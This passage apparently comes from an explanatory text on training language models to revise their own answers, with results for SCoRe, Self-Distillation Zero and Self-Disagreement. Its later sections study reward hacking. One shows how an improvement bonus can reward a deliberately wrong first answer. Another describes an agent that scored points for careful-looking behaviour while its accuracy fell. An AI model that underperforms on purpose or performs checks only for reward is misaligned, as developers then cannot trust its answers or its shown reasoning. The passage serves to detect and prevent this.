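SCoRe trained models on only one round of revision. When Kumar and colleagues asked the model for up to ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

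### Learning from the model's own successful revisions

*Self-Distillation Zero*, from April 2026, returns to imitation. Its first phase fine-tunes the model on its own successful revisions, and its second tries to improve the model's first answers. In the second phase, the model writes a solution, and a copy of the model frozen after the first phase reads it along with a sentence that indicates whether it was right. The copy then gives a probability for every possible token at each point in the solution, and training moves the model towards those probabilities, so a single right-or-wrong result provides guidance for every token.

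The table shows how this affected a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's results on AIME 2024 problems. GRPO is ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers. In SDFT, the model learns from a copy of itself that can see a worked solution.

| Training | First answer right | After revision | Net repair rate | Tokens in first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 60.7% | 2.7% | 3,708 |
| GRPO | 65.2% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 4,432 |
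| SDFT | 63.3% | 64.7% | 3.8% | 3,630 |
| First phase only | 66.7% | 71.7% | 15.0% | 8,458 |
| Both phases | 68.3% | 73.6% | 16.7% | 3,518 |

The net repair rate is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. The gain is repairs minus damage (right answers made wrong), and *Self-Distillation Zero* doesn't report the two separately. Damage was probably rare, because when the first answer was right, the model received oracle feedback confirming it and an instruction only to rephrase.

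The test also lacks a comparison with fresh attempts. The fully trained model got 68.3% of its individual attempts right but solved 86.7% of the problems at least once in eight tries. Starting over would therefore have fixed some of its errors without using the failed solution.

The first phase was still essential. Training with only the second phase gave a net repair rate of 2.6%, no better than before training. The first phase trained the model to write a revision and also to write the whole sequence of attempt, verdict and revision. Training only on the revisions gave a net repair rate of 12.1%, while training only on the whole sequences gave 7.2%.

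Revision markers became more common during the first phase and less common during the second. The second phase also cut the length of first answers by more than half, but the model revised about as well when asked. Its average accuracy on eight mathematics and programming tests reached 60.3%, compared with 53.1% for GRPO.

### Rewarding a model for answering its own objections

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, November 2026) describes Self-Disagreement, a training method that rewards a model's decisions about whether an objection is right, but never the objection itself. The model answers a question, then argues against that answer in a separate context. Back in its original role, it decides whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer.

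A right first answer earns 1 point, a right final answer another 1, and a correct ruling 0.4. The final answer earns 2 points instead of 1 if both the first answer and the opposing answer were wrong. The model loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer or rejecting a right correction. If the ruling matches what the model does next, the main cases are:

| First answer | Opposing answer | Final answer | Total reward |
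|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |

Abbasloo and Cheng tested the method on 327 questions with objections from 17 sources, including much stronger models. They also trained their own version of SCoRe on the same data. The repair and damage rates below follow from their breakdown of the results.

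| Model and training | First answer right | Repair rate | Damage rate | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 68.2% | 45% | 28% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 70.8% | 45% | 29% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 72.9% | 28% | 6% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, none | 40.1% | 52% | 47% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 55.7% | 52% | 44% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 58.4% | 32% | 7% | 67.4% |

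Self-Disagreement cut damage sharply but also made the models repair fewer errors. In this test, models make most repairs by accepting a right answer from the objection, so some of the decline came from rejecting good corrections. When neither the first answer nor the objection was right, Qwen found the right answer 3.5% of the time before training and 4.3% after. Gemma's rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, though the mix of questions had changed.

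The models became more selective about which objections they accepted, not just more stubborn. In another test, every version of Qwen judged the same first answers and the same objections from Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Self-Disagreement, Qwen kept 78.0% of right answers when the objection was wrong, up from 30.6%. Its acceptance of right objections fell by less, from 97.0% to 73.4%.

In the result closest to intrinsic self-correction, the model responds only to its own objections. On nine benchmarks, untrained Qwen fell from 53.3% to 50.0% after arguing with itself, while trained Qwen went from 55.6% to 55.9%. Untrained Gemma fell from 27.0% to 19.9%, while trained Gemma rose from 36.9% to 37.8%. Training stopped the exchange from lowering scores, but the trained models would have done almost as well by keeping their first answers.

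The comparison also puts SCoRe at a disadvantage, since SCoRe trains a model to review its work without an opposing argument. Abbasloo and Cheng trained their Qwen version for 250 steps, compared with 3,000 for the original mathematics model, and tested it on a task it hadn't been trained on. Its poor result shows that SCoRe's training didn't transfer to handling objections, but doesn't contradict the original model's gains.

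Changing the reward while keeping the exchange the same shows more directly which rewards work. These figures come from one Qwen training run per reward, with the model responding to its own objections.

| What earns a reward | First answer right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 69.1% | 60.6% |
| Both answers | 70.3% | 68.2% |
| Both answers, with extra credit and penalties but no ruling | 68.2% | 59.9% |
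| The full reward, including the ruling | 71.0% | 72.2% |

Rewarding the final answer helped a lot, but adding extra credit and penalties without a ruling removed the benefit. The full reward worked best, perhaps because the ruling makes the model assess the objection before it answers. With only one run per reward, the exact ranking is uncertain.

The size of the penalties also affects how often a model keeps or changes its answers. When Abbasloo and Cheng quadrupled the penalty for rejecting a right correction, the model accepted right objections more often (up 6.5 points) but kept right answers less often (down 5.3 points). The average of the two rates hardly changed, so the larger penalty mostly made the model more willing to switch.

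### Making the first answer worse

A reward for improvement can encourage a model to give a bad first answer so that it has something to fix. Whether this pays depends on how much credit the first answer gets for what happens later. Suppose it receives its own reward plus a fraction γ of the second answer's reward, including SCoRe's progress bonus. The two routes to a right final answer then earn:

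> right, then right: 1 + γ

> wrong, then right: γ × (1 + α)

A wrong answer followed by a right one gets more total reward than two right answers whenever γ × α is greater than 1. With full credit (γ = 1) and SCoRe's α of 10, a planted error followed by a repair would get a total reward of 11, while two right answers would get 2. SCoRe avoids this incentive by setting γ to 0, so each answer gets credit only for its own reward.

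Kumar and colleagues also tried a γ of 0.8 with an α of 1. Two right answers then earned 1.8, and correcting a wrong first answer earned 1.6. Getting the first answer wrong on purpose would have lowered the reward, but the model still stopped revising. A bonus that shares credit between the answers can therefore be too weak to keep the model revising, or strong enough to reward deliberate errors in the first answer.

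A drawback of setting γ to 0 is that a first attempt gets no credit for making a later correction easier. This setting also requires a clear boundary between attempts. A long reasoning trace may contain several candidate answers and many smaller corrections, with no obvious end to the first attempt.

Abbasloo and Cheng share credit across the whole exchange, but their point values limit the incentive to plant errors because the maximum total is 2.4 whether the first answer is right or wrong. They still report seeing models worsen their first answers in their own code, but they don't give figures or say which reward caused it.

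One of the alternative rewards did favour planted errors. It gave up to 2.7 for a wrong first answer that the model then corrected by itself, and 1.9 for a right answer that it kept. After 150 training steps, first-answer accuracy was 70.6%, close to the 71.0% under the standard reward. The model had apparently not learned to exploit the difference by then, though one short run can't show that it never would.

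To check for this exploit, developers have to compare the model's first answers with those of a model trained only to answer correctly, because first answers can improve during training and still be worse than they could have been. Self-Disagreement passes this check on the nine benchmarks. Its first answers were right 55.6% of the time with Qwen and 36.9% with Gemma, compared with 54.1% and 37.0% after accuracy-only training. The check can't detect whether a model rejects good corrections, so developers have to measure that separately.

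### Earning points for careful behaviour

A developer might instead reward behaviour that usually accompanies good reasoning, such as checking an answer. The model can then learn to earn the reward without getting more answers right. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this happening with a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches documents to answer questions. The book doesn't test rewards for reflective phrases, but those could fail in the same way.

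The agent earned points for a correct answer and for using words found in the documents it retrieved. It lost points for excessive searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. The reward was a simple sum of these points, so a wrong answer could still score well for careful-looking behaviour.

Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while its training reward rose to about 0.50. Training broke down at step 1,302. With the maximum reply length doubled, it still broke down at step 1,416.

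The remedy was to make the behaviour points depend on whether the answer was correct:

> reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × behaviour points

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the right one, from 0 to 1, and σ is the sigmoid function, which makes the change gradual. The agent receives none of the behaviour points when F1 is 0, 31% of them when it is 0.5 and 73% when it is 1. In the book's comparison, an agent trained without this gate survived but performed worse.

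When a task is so hard that nearly every answer is wrong, the gate almost never lets the behaviour points count, so they can't help the model learn. The book recommends fine-tuning the model first, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions. The formula also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so an agent that fails after ten repeated searches is penalised no more than one that fails after a single search.

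For self-correction, the larger problem is that the gate doesn't depend on whether the behaviour helped. Suppose a developer uses it to offer 0.2 points for checking an answer. On the cinema problem, a model that answers 42 earns 1 point. If it adds "let me double-check" and repeats 42, it earns about 1.15, the same as a model that starts with 60, checks its work and corrects the answer to 42. The gate stops the model from gaining points for checks that end in a wrong answer, but it still rewards performed self-correction whenever the final answer is right.
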